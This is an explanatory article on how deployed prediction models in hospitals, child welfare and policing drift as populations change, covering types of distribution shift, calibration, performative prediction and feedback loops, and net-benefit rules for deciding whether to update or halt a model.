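# Adapting or halting a deployed AI model as the community it serves changes

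## Why a deployed model stops fitting the people it serves

A deployed model is a trained model whose outputs already inform decisions about people. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to get worse, benefit offices to pick claims for a second look, and child-welfare agencies to decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, child-welfare hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of data elements to predict how likely a child reported for abuse or neglect is to later enter foster care. According to the county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the score supplements the screener's judgement, and the county moved to a second version in December 2018.

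A model of this kind is built from old records whose outcomes the agency already knows. An algorithm searches those records for a rule that turns what the agency knew about each person (the inputs) into a predicted risk, and the rule then usually stays the same until somebody changes it. The local community, meaning the people whom the model's outputs affect at one site or in one area, may already differ from the people in the old records on the first day of use, and it keeps changing afterwards. Researchers call a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives a distribution shift, or dataset shift. Whoever runs the model has to decide whether to respond by adjusting it, halting it, or doing nothing.

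A model is already somewhat out of date when it is deployed. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that if an outcome grows steadily more common over five years and developers fit a model to all five years of data, its predictions match the middle of the period, not the end. Such a model is about two and a half years behind before it is deployed.

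### Differences between places and differences over time

*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "setting drift", where a hospital uses a model in a setting unlike the one its training data came from, from "temporal drift", where a single setting changes over time. Settings can differ widely even among hospitals doing the same job. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres in 7 countries. Tumours were malignant in 26% of patients at the specialist cancer centres and 10% at the other centres. Mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56.

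A hospital can look for a difference in setting before launch by testing the model on its own patients (local validation). Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, suggest recording the model's predictions for a while without showing them to staff, then comparing them with what happened. They see no reason to expect one model to fit everywhere, and write that if a model predicting hospital readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. A model that does well before launch can still stop fitting the hospital's patients later, so they want hospitals to repeat the test.

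### Four kinds of shift

To distinguish the kinds, this section uses X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) describes who is in the data, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y|X) is how likely the outcome is for a person with given inputs.

The mix of people a model serves can change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, gives the example of an urban hospital that buys rural primary-care practices and so sees a different mix of patients. If only the mix changes, the shift is called covariate shift. The distribution of patient characteristics, P(X), changes, while the risk for patients with given characteristics, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, the hospital may see more 70-year-olds, but a 70-year-old with a given test result runs the same risk as before. A model that estimated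 everyone's risk correctly before the shift would still do so. Errors become more likely when the shift brings in more people of kinds that were rare in the training data, because the model's rule for them is partly guesswork.

The outcome can also become more or less common. For example, flu patients have much the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more of the people with those symptoms have flu in January. This is called label shift. P(Y) changes, but people with the outcome look the same as before as a group, and so do people without it.

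The relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), can itself change, which is usually called concept shift. Fever used to count as a warning of bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In spring 2020 Covid-19 gave many patients a fever for another reason, and the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert that April. A missing input can also produce concept shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model that was trained on people in West Virginia, without education as an input, and then applied in Maryland. Education levels differ between the two states, so the same recorded inputs pointed to different outcomes, although education might matter in the same way in both. The paper notes that adding the missing input can cost less than collecting enough Maryland data to train a new model.

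Finally, the way staff or machines record the inputs can change while the people stay the same. When American health care switched from the ICD-9 disease codes to ICD-10, 1 in 6 diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell by more than 20% without any wave of illness, according to a study of 18 million adults that Finlayson and colleagues cite in the supplement to their letter. Because an algorithm relies only on the record, a change in recording can look like any of the other shifts, but it may be much simpler to fix. The same supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose performance suddenly worsened when the hospital changed its data software. The model worked across both systems once researchers changed how the data was entered into it.

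Recording also differs from place to place. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), by the MGH CLAI research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, analysed dementia codes from more than 3,000 US counties. It reports that counties with more rural residents, and those with more Black or Hispanic dementia patients, coded less like the national pattern. The group concludes that the same code means different things in different places. That is plausible, though the study measured coding habits, not whether the diagnoses were correct. More careful measurement does not reliably solve the problem, because a model trained on rough measurements can do worse when it receives precise ones, as Van Calster and colleagues warn.

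Which kind of shift dominates seems to depend on the comparison. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) used census data from all fifty US states for 2014 to 2018, with income above $50,000 as the outcome. States differed from one another mostly in who lived there, while each state changed over the years mostly in how common the outcome was. The fixed threshold may exaggerate the change over time, since ordinary wage growth carries people across it. In hospital patients with heart failure, *Validation of prediction models* found that the risk of death varied substantially between centres and between periods, but the relationship between the inputs and that risk stayed nearly the same. Where that pattern holds, operators face the easiest shift to correct, a change in how common the outcome is, though it can still do a good deal of damage before anyone corrects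 it.

### One alert at two clinics

Take an alert that picks up 80% of the patients who have some condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Two clinics install it. At Clinic A, 10% of patients have the condition; at Clinic B, 2% do. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Patients without it | 900 | 980 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those with it) | 80 | 16 |
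| False alerts (10% of those without it) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

Clinics A and B use the same model, which at both clinics flags 80% of patients who have the condition and 10% of those who don't. Nearly half of the alerts are correct at Clinic A, but only one in seven is correct at Clinic B, where the condition is less common. If p is the proportion of patients who have the condition, the share of correct alerts is 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)). This share falls as p falls because more of the alerts are for healthy patients.

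Something similar happened over time at the US Veterans Health Administration, which scores more than 5 million veterans for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the results of flagging the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. Between 2017 and 2021, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0% among all veterans and from 18.3% to 14.3% among those flagged. The score still identified just under half of the true cases. Its false-alarm rate rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, though in a population that size the extra false alarms came to about 18,000 people. If the detection and false-alarm rates had stayed at their 2017 values and only the frequency of the outcome had changed, the clinic formula would give about 15% for flagged veterans,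 so the rarer outcome accounts for most of the fall.

### Calibration and ranking

If the software printed "47% risk" beside each alert, the figure would be right at Clinic A and more than three times too high at Clinic B. The model is calibrated at Clinic A but not at Clinic B. Calibration means that predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 20% of people given a 20% risk have the outcome.

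How well a model ranks people is separate from how well it is calibrated. A model ranks well if people who go on to have the outcome mostly get higher scores than people who don't. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it with the c-statistic (also called the AUC), the chance that a randomly picked person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly picked person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Doubling every predicted risk would ruin a model's calibration but wouldn't change its c-statistic, because the scores would stay in the same order.

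Calibration problems are easy to miss because developers most often publish the c-statistic. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, tested on 2 million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with c-statistics of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

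Calibration is also what usually goes first when circumstances change. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, is the standard example, and the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues gives the figures from 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the prediction had risen to 7.6% and deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which pushed the predictions up, while surgery and aftercare had probably improved. The c-statistic showed no steady decline over the decade. (Deaths can also fall because a model works, if its warnings lead to treatment that prevents them; this is one form of performativity, the effect of predictions on the outcomes by which people later judge them.)

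A model's ranking can also fail, and then correct averages are of little use. Researchers trained a model to detect hip fractures on X-rays and got a c-statistic of 0.78. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, similar characteristics, scanner type and order priority, the c-statistic dropped to 0.52. The model had apparently learned largely which patients hospitals send to which scanner.

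### The possible responses

An operator who finds a poor fit can respond in several ways. In rough order of severity:

1. Leaving the model alone changes nothing, and needs monitoring good enough to show that the misfit is tolerable.
2. Moving the alert threshold changes how high a predicted risk must be before staff receive an alert, and needs a judgement about how many false alerts one caught case is worth.
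3. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and needs local records with known outcomes.
4. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, local set of data, and needs access to the model itself as well as labelled examples.
5. Retraining fits the model again on newer data, and needs far more of that data and people able to build and test what is in effect a new model.
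6. Restriction confines the model to some uses or groups, and needs performance figures for each of them.
7. Suspension stops all use for a time, and needs another way of making the decisions and a condition for switching the model back on.
8. Retirement stops use for good, and needs a permanent replacement.

Severity here means how far a response departs from the existing model, not how much effort it takes. A hospital can suspend an alert in an afternoon, while retraining a model may take months. Not every organisation can use every response. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) notes that the licence for a commercial model may forbid the buyer to recalibrate or retrain it, which leaves little besides the least and most severe responses.

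Leaving a model unchanged is sometimes right even when its predictions drift. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses one model to compare actual readmissions with the number expected. If readmissions fall below the prediction, the hospital may be improving, and recalibrating the model would hide any improvement.

The same hospital provides an unusually clear example of when restricting a model's use might make sense. Its suicide risk model flagged about 19 patients for each one who went on to attempt or seriously consider suicide. In February 2021 that figure jumped to 136, after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was still 22, so the model did not need repair for those patients. Davis and colleagues add that the wider use might still be worthwhile, so the jump alone did not show that the hospital should restrict the model.

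Researchers disagree about what should guide the choice. Finlayson and colleagues match the response to the cause. They recommend recalibrating when a disease becomes more or less common, retraining when new codes cannot be translated into old ones, and considering switching the model off when something unforeseen happens. Ong and colleagues think the cause matters less than how badly performance has fallen, and they treat fine-tuning and retraining as the same process at different scales. Their evidence comes from two of their own projects, which involved tracing structures in eye scans. For models that predict risk, the cause seems to matter more than they allow. The printed 47% at Clinic B is wrong by a factor of three, but one correction for the lower rate of disease would fix it. A much smaller error might require a new model if it arose because the relation between inputs and outcome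 no longer held.

Recalibration would make the figure at Clinic B accurate, but 86% of those alerts would still be wrong. Raising the threshold would lower that share, but the alert would then miss more than the 4 cases in 20 that it misses now.

### What takes over when the model is off

When a model is halted, the decisions it was used for still have to be made. At a hotline, for example, someone still has to decide whether to send an investigator. The fallback is whatever makes those decisions in the model's place, such as staff judgement, a simpler rule or an older tool. Halting a model means choosing the fallback over it, so evidence that the model performs badly doesn't justify a halt without evidence of how the fallback performs.

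Whether Clinic B should switch off its alert depends partly on how well its doctors would do without it. With the alert on, the clinic finds 16 of its 20 cases and sends 98 healthy people for a needless test. Suppose that the doctors, working without the alert, would find 10 cases and send 30 healthy people for the test. Switching off the alert would then miss 6 more cases and spare 68 people a needless test. If the doctors would instead find 15 cases with the same 30 needless tests, switching off would miss only one more case. The alert is equally inaccurate in both scenarios, and only the doctors' unaided performance differs. Whether missing 6 cases outweighs avoiding 68 false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Statisticians express this trade-off as net benefit, which is the number of correct alerts minus the number of false alerts, with the false ones weighted by their relative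 harm.

Few operators know their fallback's numbers this well. Rittenhouse (2026) studied how child welfare decisions changed when the Allegheny tool gave screeners a predictive score, and found smaller gaps between Black and White children both in which reports the county investigated and in how often it removed children from home. Many people would expect such a score to widen racial disparities. The evidence comes from one county and one tool, but if halting the tool reversed the effect, a county that halted it for the sake of equity would increase the disparities.

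The staff who would take over from a model can also change. Finlayson and colleagues cite mammography, where radiologists who relied too heavily on detection software became worse at spotting disease. Staff who take over after some years may therefore be less skilled than those who worked before the model was introduced. Changes that make a model less reliable can also affect human judgment. When hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, a positive result became a less reliable sign of a heart attack, so doctors had to relearn what it meant, just as developers had to update their models.

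## Mathematical results on retraining a model that changes its own data

Deploying a model can cause a distribution shift. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A hospital that predicts a readmission may arrange a follow-up visit that prevents it, which makes the prediction self-defeating. Predictions that affect the outcomes they predict are called performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes shifts caused by a model's own use from shifts that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a population. Operators usually respond to both by retraining, but the result is much harder to predict when the old model has influenced the new data.

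### Stable models and best models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Write θ for the numbers that define a model, its parameters. The distribution map, D, pairs each possible model with the data that would result from deploying it, D(θ). A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by squaring the difference between prediction and outcome. An operator who retrains collects the data that the current model gave rise to and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on them:

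θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(now))

The operator then deploys the new model, collects data again and retrains. If retraining returns the same model, that model is performatively stable. No other model fits the data collected after its deployment better, so further retraining doesn't change it.

A stable model need not be the best one. Finding the best one requires comparing every model on the data it would bring about, and retraining never does this because it holds the data fixed while it searches for a better model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an operator can check whether a model is stable by looking at that model alone, but checking whether it is the best requires knowing how people would respond to all the others.

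Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stable model and the best one with a biased coin. People come in two kinds, X = +1 and X = −1. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the two kinds and ε is the influence of the prediction. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the best has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for the first kind, and 75% of them have the outcome. The best model predicts 83%, but only 77% have it. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its predictions push the true probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which makes outcomes easier to predict. "Best" refers only to prediction error, so if the outcome is default on a loan, the best model drives more of the riskier borrowers into default than the stable one does.

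Whether retraining reaches a stable model at all depends on how strongly the data respond. In words, it does if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, compared with how sharply the loss function singles out one best model. In symbols:

ε < γ/L

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε in earth mover's distance (roughly, how far probability must be carried to turn one distribution into the other). The constant γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum, and L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Perdomo and colleagues write β for L, but β has another meaning below. When the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

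Without the condition, retraining can continue forever without settling on one model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Navigation software can produce a similar effect if it recommends a clear road as the fastest and so many drivers take it that it jams.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and best models lie close together when the influence is weak. The bound on the distance between them grows in proportion to ε, so it becomes less informative as the influence gets stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example in which retraining converges, as the theory predicts, but to the model with the highest loss on its own data. The paper concludes that stability in such settings is "a vacuous guarantee of performance."

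These results all assume that people respond to a given model in the same way whenever it is deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of memory, because the world reacts to each model as if it were the first. The assumption fails when staff have learned to ignore an alert, or when a neighbourhood's residents are changing for reasons unrelated to the model.

### When the model's influence is strong

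The condition ε < γ/L covers models with a weak influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a paper from July 2026, deals with strong influence, and pays for it with a specific assumption about how outcomes respond. For people with given inputs X, the average outcome is

α × s(X) + β × (deployed prediction for X)

The stable signal, s, is whatever the model can't affect. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. The signal is the video's quality, and the prediction affects watch time because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently. The strength of the signal is α, and the strength of the model's influence is β.

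The operator retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty, δ, on large predictions. For a person whose average outcome is m, that means choosing the prediction a that minimises (a − m)² + δa². The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Replacing m with the assumed average outcome gives the update rule:

next prediction = (α × s + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

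At a fixed point the next prediction equals the current one. Call it p. Then (1 + δ)p = αs + βp, so

p = α/(1 + δ − β) × s

Each round multiplies the distance from this fixed point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Otherwise, it converges only if it starts at the fixed point. The table tracks predictions in three settings, as multiples of s, starting from a model that predicts exactly the signal.

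| Round of retraining | α = 0.2, β = 0.5, δ = 0 | α = 0.2, β = 1.2, δ = 0 | α = 0.2, β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 2.46 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 3.15 | 0.80 |
| Long run | 0.40 | grows without limit | 0.67 |

With β = 0.5, predictions settle at 0.4 times the signal. They are accurate because the average outcome is also 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, but the prediction itself causes half of that outcome. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, each prediction raises the outcome by more than its own size, so predictions grow without limit. A penalty of 0.5 stops this growth, and predictions settle at 0.67.

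With the penalty, the settled model underestimates outcomes by a third, because at a prediction of 0.67 the average outcome is 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.67 = 1.0. By the same algebra, outcomes are 1 + δ times the prediction for any α and β. Hardt states that the direction of the signal survives, meaning the order in which the model ranks people or videos, but the size of the predictions does not. If clicks depend 90% on the model's own display order and 10% on quality, suitable retraining still ends up ranking by quality. A correct ranking is good enough for a list of videos, but software that shows a patient's risk as a percentage would also need recalibration.

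Without a penalty, the setting with β = 1.2 does have a stable model, at 0.2/(1 − 1.2) = −1 times the signal. This model ranks everybody backwards, and the outcomes it produces match its predictions, because 0.2 − 1.2 = −1. It is a clear case of a model that fits its own data perfectly but is no use to anyone. Retraining moves away from this model unless it starts there.

The ranking is also preserved only if β is the same for everyone. Hardt analyzes the case where β varies, in which the fixed-point formula applies to each kind of person separately. For example, two groups might have the same signal, α = 0.2 and no penalty. If staff act on the predictions for the first group (β = 0.5) and ignore them for the second (β = 0), predictions settle at 0.4 of the signal for the first and 0.2 for the second. The model then ranks the first group above the second, although they differ only in how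 staff respond to the score.

An operator can estimate the model's influence from three successive models. In the first column of the table, the prediction changes by −0.30 and then by −0.15, so β is −0.15/−0.30 = 0.5. This works when only the model is changing the data. If the signal also drifts, as it normally does in a community that keeps changing, the ratio mixes the two effects. Retraining within the limits still removes the influence of the starting model, but the predictions may keep shifting with the signal and never settle.

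Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output. If a tenth of each round's training text is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance from the real distribution halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the earlier text and add new text in the same proportions, halving the distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as they have already run.

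### An alert that prevents the outcome it predicts

β is negative when a higher prediction makes the outcome less likely, which is the purpose of most clinical alerts. Take patients whose risk of getting worse is 30% if nobody warns the staff, and suppose that each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to remove half a point of real risk (α = 1, β = −0.5). Developers trained the first model before there was an alert, so it predicts 30%, and the extra care brings the true figure down to 15%. The hospital retrains on these records. The new model predicts 15%, staff do less, and 22.5% of the patients get worse. The next model predicts 22.5%, and the figure falls to about 19%. Retraining settles at 20%.

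The old model overestimated risk by a factor of two and 15% of patients got worse, while the stable model is accurate and 20% get worse. Convergence therefore does not show that anyone benefits, since these patients end up worse off than if the hospital had never retrained, although the comparison ignores the cost of the extra care and who else might have needed it. If staff reacted so strongly that β fell below −1, predictions would swing further with each round of retraining unless a penalty damped them.

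General practitioners in Scotland already see SPARRA, a score that estimates a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission, and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists performative effects among the practical difficulties of replacing the score's third version with a fourth. If a doctor prevented an admission because of the old score, the patient appears in the new training data as someone who stayed out of hospital.

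### Places and people that leave no records

Hardt allows deployment to change the mix of people in the data almost at will, on one condition. Every kind of person who could appear in the data before must still be able to appear, with an outcome attached. The proof fits each kind of person separately, so it makes no difference whether a kind supplies many records or few. If it supplies none, there is nothing to fit. (With real and limited data, few records are a problem too, since the fit becomes mostly noise.)

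Many public bodies can't meet this condition. Police officers discover offences on the streets they patrol. A child-welfare agency learns what an investigation would find only about the families it investigates. Similarly, a bank learns about repayment only from people it lends to. If these organizations use a model's scores to choose where to patrol, whom to investigate or whom to lend to, the scores also affect which outcomes enter the next training set.

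In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues use an urn of coloured balls to show what can happen when a model is retrained on data it has influenced. Their example has one officer and two areas, A and B.

1. The urn starts with red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the incidents in past records.
2. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, and its colour decides where the officer goes.
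3. The officer finds an incident with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the police return the ball and add another of the same colour. If not, they just return the ball.
5. The next morning's draw uses the new mix.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of patrols is random rather than even, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the crime rates are instead 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the officer ends up going to B every day, with probability 1. This happens because a find in B makes another visit to B more likely, while nobody finds crime in A on the days when the officer is in B. Prejudice plays no part, since the officer finds crime at exactly the true rate and records it honestly.

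Ensign and colleagues then filled the urn with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The neighbourhood with the most incidents had 609 on record, and one picked at random had 7. Estimates of drug use from public-health data were far closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so dividing officers in proportion to drug use would put 61% of them in the first neighbourhood. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the share of officers assigned to that neighbourhood moved towards 100%.

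Residents also report crimes themselves, whether or not an officer is nearby, but these reports only partly correct the patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the first neighbourhood about 66% of the patrols instead of 61%. They also simulated PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police and other forces used and some later dropped. With 180 days of past incidents as training data, its patrol rates varied greatly between runs and did not approach the true ones. Adding a large number of reports did not fix this.

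Their correction discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police were there to find them. Suppose crime is equally common in two areas, and officers find an incident on one visit in ten. Over 1,000 days they visit A 900 times and B 100 times, so they record 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The correction drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. Reports from residents stay in, and those from the area without an officer count at full weight. With this filter, the urn converges to the true ratio, and PredPol's predictions, though still noisy, fluctuate around it. The police can apply the filter to the data they feed into the program without changing the program itself.

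The filter works only if the chance of a patrol visiting each area is known and above zero, because weighting can't make up for records that were never made. It also assumes that discovered and reported crimes follow the true crime rate, though Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. The filter is meant only to make patrols match crime, which doesn't establish whether residents benefit from them.

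### Rising accuracy and worse outcomes

Feedback ruins the predictions in the urn, but it can also improve a model's measured performance by harming people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects, so it decides to reserve the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses the growth rate of the tumour, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

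Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When the hospital treated everyone, 100 patients survived and the model's c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks people, was 0.60. Under the new policy, 80 survive and the c-statistic rises to 0.71, because the patients whom the model expected to die now do so more often. In the simulations in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies could also raise the c-statistic by more than 0.1, without extreme assumptions about how well treatment works.

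A rise or fall in the c-statistic after deployment can therefore mean benefit or harm, depending on who received treatment before and whom the model now selects.

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the c-statistic rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
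| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The proof assumes that the model splits patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the old policy treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the top row resembles an ordinary warning system that prompts a new treatment, and in that case the c-statistic falls when the model works. An operator who halted every model with a falling c-statistic would switch off some that work, so monitoring is harder whenever a model affects outcomes.

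Calibration is no safer a test. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, its use hasn't changed the outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions. The stable model in the hospital example above is calibrated once in use, but it wasn't before deployment, when it would have predicted 20% for patients whose risk was 30%.

### Retraining simulated on hospital records

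Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated deployments with these loops using real data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems. When a model correctly predicted a death, the researchers sometimes changed the record to "survived", as if staff had acted on the warning and saved the patient. They varied the share of correct warnings changed this way from 5% to 75%. They also changed the record to "died" for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared, to represent neglect of people with low scores.

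*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* describes a retraining experiment on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering 2008 to 2019 and divided into ten periods. The experiment trained a model on one period, changed records in the next as the model's use might have changed them, retrained, and so on. Each model's threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths. Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining lowered the c-statistic from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised the false-alarm rate from 56% to 73%. Averaged over all rounds, the false-alarm rate was 40% with no intervention, 52% when 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, and 59% when 50% did. These figures come from the preprint; the journal version came out in October 2023.

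A drop that large from so few saved patients is surprising. The simulated neglect may explain part of it, since each neglected patient adds a death that looks like a low-risk case in the data. Performance fell for a round or two of retraining, then roughly levelled off at a worse level than before. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the arithmetic for a negative β.

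A hospital can have the same problem without retraining a model. In a second experiment, on Mount Sinai data from New York, the deployed model predicted acute kidney injury, and the researchers then built a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of these deaths no longer appeared in the records. Most of the damage to the new model did not show in its c-statistic, which fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. The area under its precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alerts are correct and matters more when deaths are rare, fell from 0.23 to 0.16. This time the model overestimated risk.

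Vaid and colleagues count all of this as lost validity, while van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that lower accuracy can be a sign of patients doing well. The two views are compatible, because the first model loses accuracy by helping to save patients. The harm comes later, when developers train a new model on records that show dangerous signs followed by good outcomes but omit the treatment in between. The new model then rates the next patient with those signs as safe.

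Vaid and colleagues tested two remedies, which were adding a record of when staff acted on a prediction as an input and leaving treated patients out of the training data. In the retraining experiment, these measures mostly restored the precision-recall figure but not the false-alarm rate. In the kidney experiment, they made no noticeable difference once warnings worked often. Vaid still recommends, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, that health systems promptly start tracking the people whom predictions affect. Without such a record, a later developer cannot tell a patient who was never in danger from one whom an alert saved.

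## Statistical rules for accepting an update or stopping

A clinic that already uses an alert has to choose between accepting a new version, keeping the old one and switching the alert off. Each choice leads to some number of cases found and false alarms. To compare the choices, the clinic needs to put both counts on a single scale and know how much of any difference could be due to chance.

### Net benefit

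Written per patient, with w for the weight of a false alert relative to a correct one, the formula is:

net benefit = (correct alerts − w × false alerts) / number of patients

The weight comes from asking staff how high a patient's risk would have to be before they ordered the test. If they say 15%, they see no net benefit or harm in testing a group in which 15 of every 100 people have the condition, so the good from 15 correct tests equals the harm from 85 needless ones. Each needless test therefore has a weight of 15/85 = 0.176, and one correct alert offsets the harm of about 5.7 false ones. In general, w = t/(1 − t), where t is the risk at which staff would order the test.

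With this weight, the alert that Clinics A and B share gets a different verdict at each:

- Clinic A: (80 − 0.176 × 90) / 1,000 = +0.064
- Clinic B: (16 − 0.176 × 98) / 1,000 = −0.001

Testing nobody scores zero, so the same model should run at Clinic A and be off at Clinic B. The model also has to beat testing everybody, as *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* points out. Testing everybody would score −0.059 at Clinic A and −0.153 at Clinic B, but this kind of policy sometimes does much better. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* tested a model called SWEDEHEART-AI on heart-attack patients. At a threshold of 15%, the model scored 39.3 per 1,000 patients better than treating nobody, but only 13.2 better than treating everybody.

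The table shows how the verdict depends on the weight. The last column assumes, as before, that Clinic B's doctors would find 10 cases and order 30 needless tests without the alert.

| False alerts that one correct alert is worth | Clinic A, net benefit per 1,000 | Clinic B, net benefit per 1,000 | Clinic B's doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +75.5 | +11.1 | +8.5 |
| 10 | +71.0 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
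| 5.7 | +64.1 | −1.3 | +4.7 |
| 2 | +35.0 | −33.0 | −5.0 |
| 1 | −10.0 | −82.0 | −20.0 |

Using the alert is better than testing nobody when the share of alerts that are correct is above the threshold t. At Clinic B that share is 14%, just under the threshold of 15%, so giving needless tests slightly less weight would reverse the result. Compared with the doctors, the alert finds 6 more cases but leads to 68 more needless tests, so it is better only if finding one case is worth more than about 11 needless tests. If finding a case is worth 10 needless tests, the alert is better than testing nobody but worse than the doctors.

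A good fallback could also justify switching off the model at Clinic A. A checklist that found 70 of the clinic's 100 cases with 30 false alarms would score 64.7 per 1,000, slightly more than the model.

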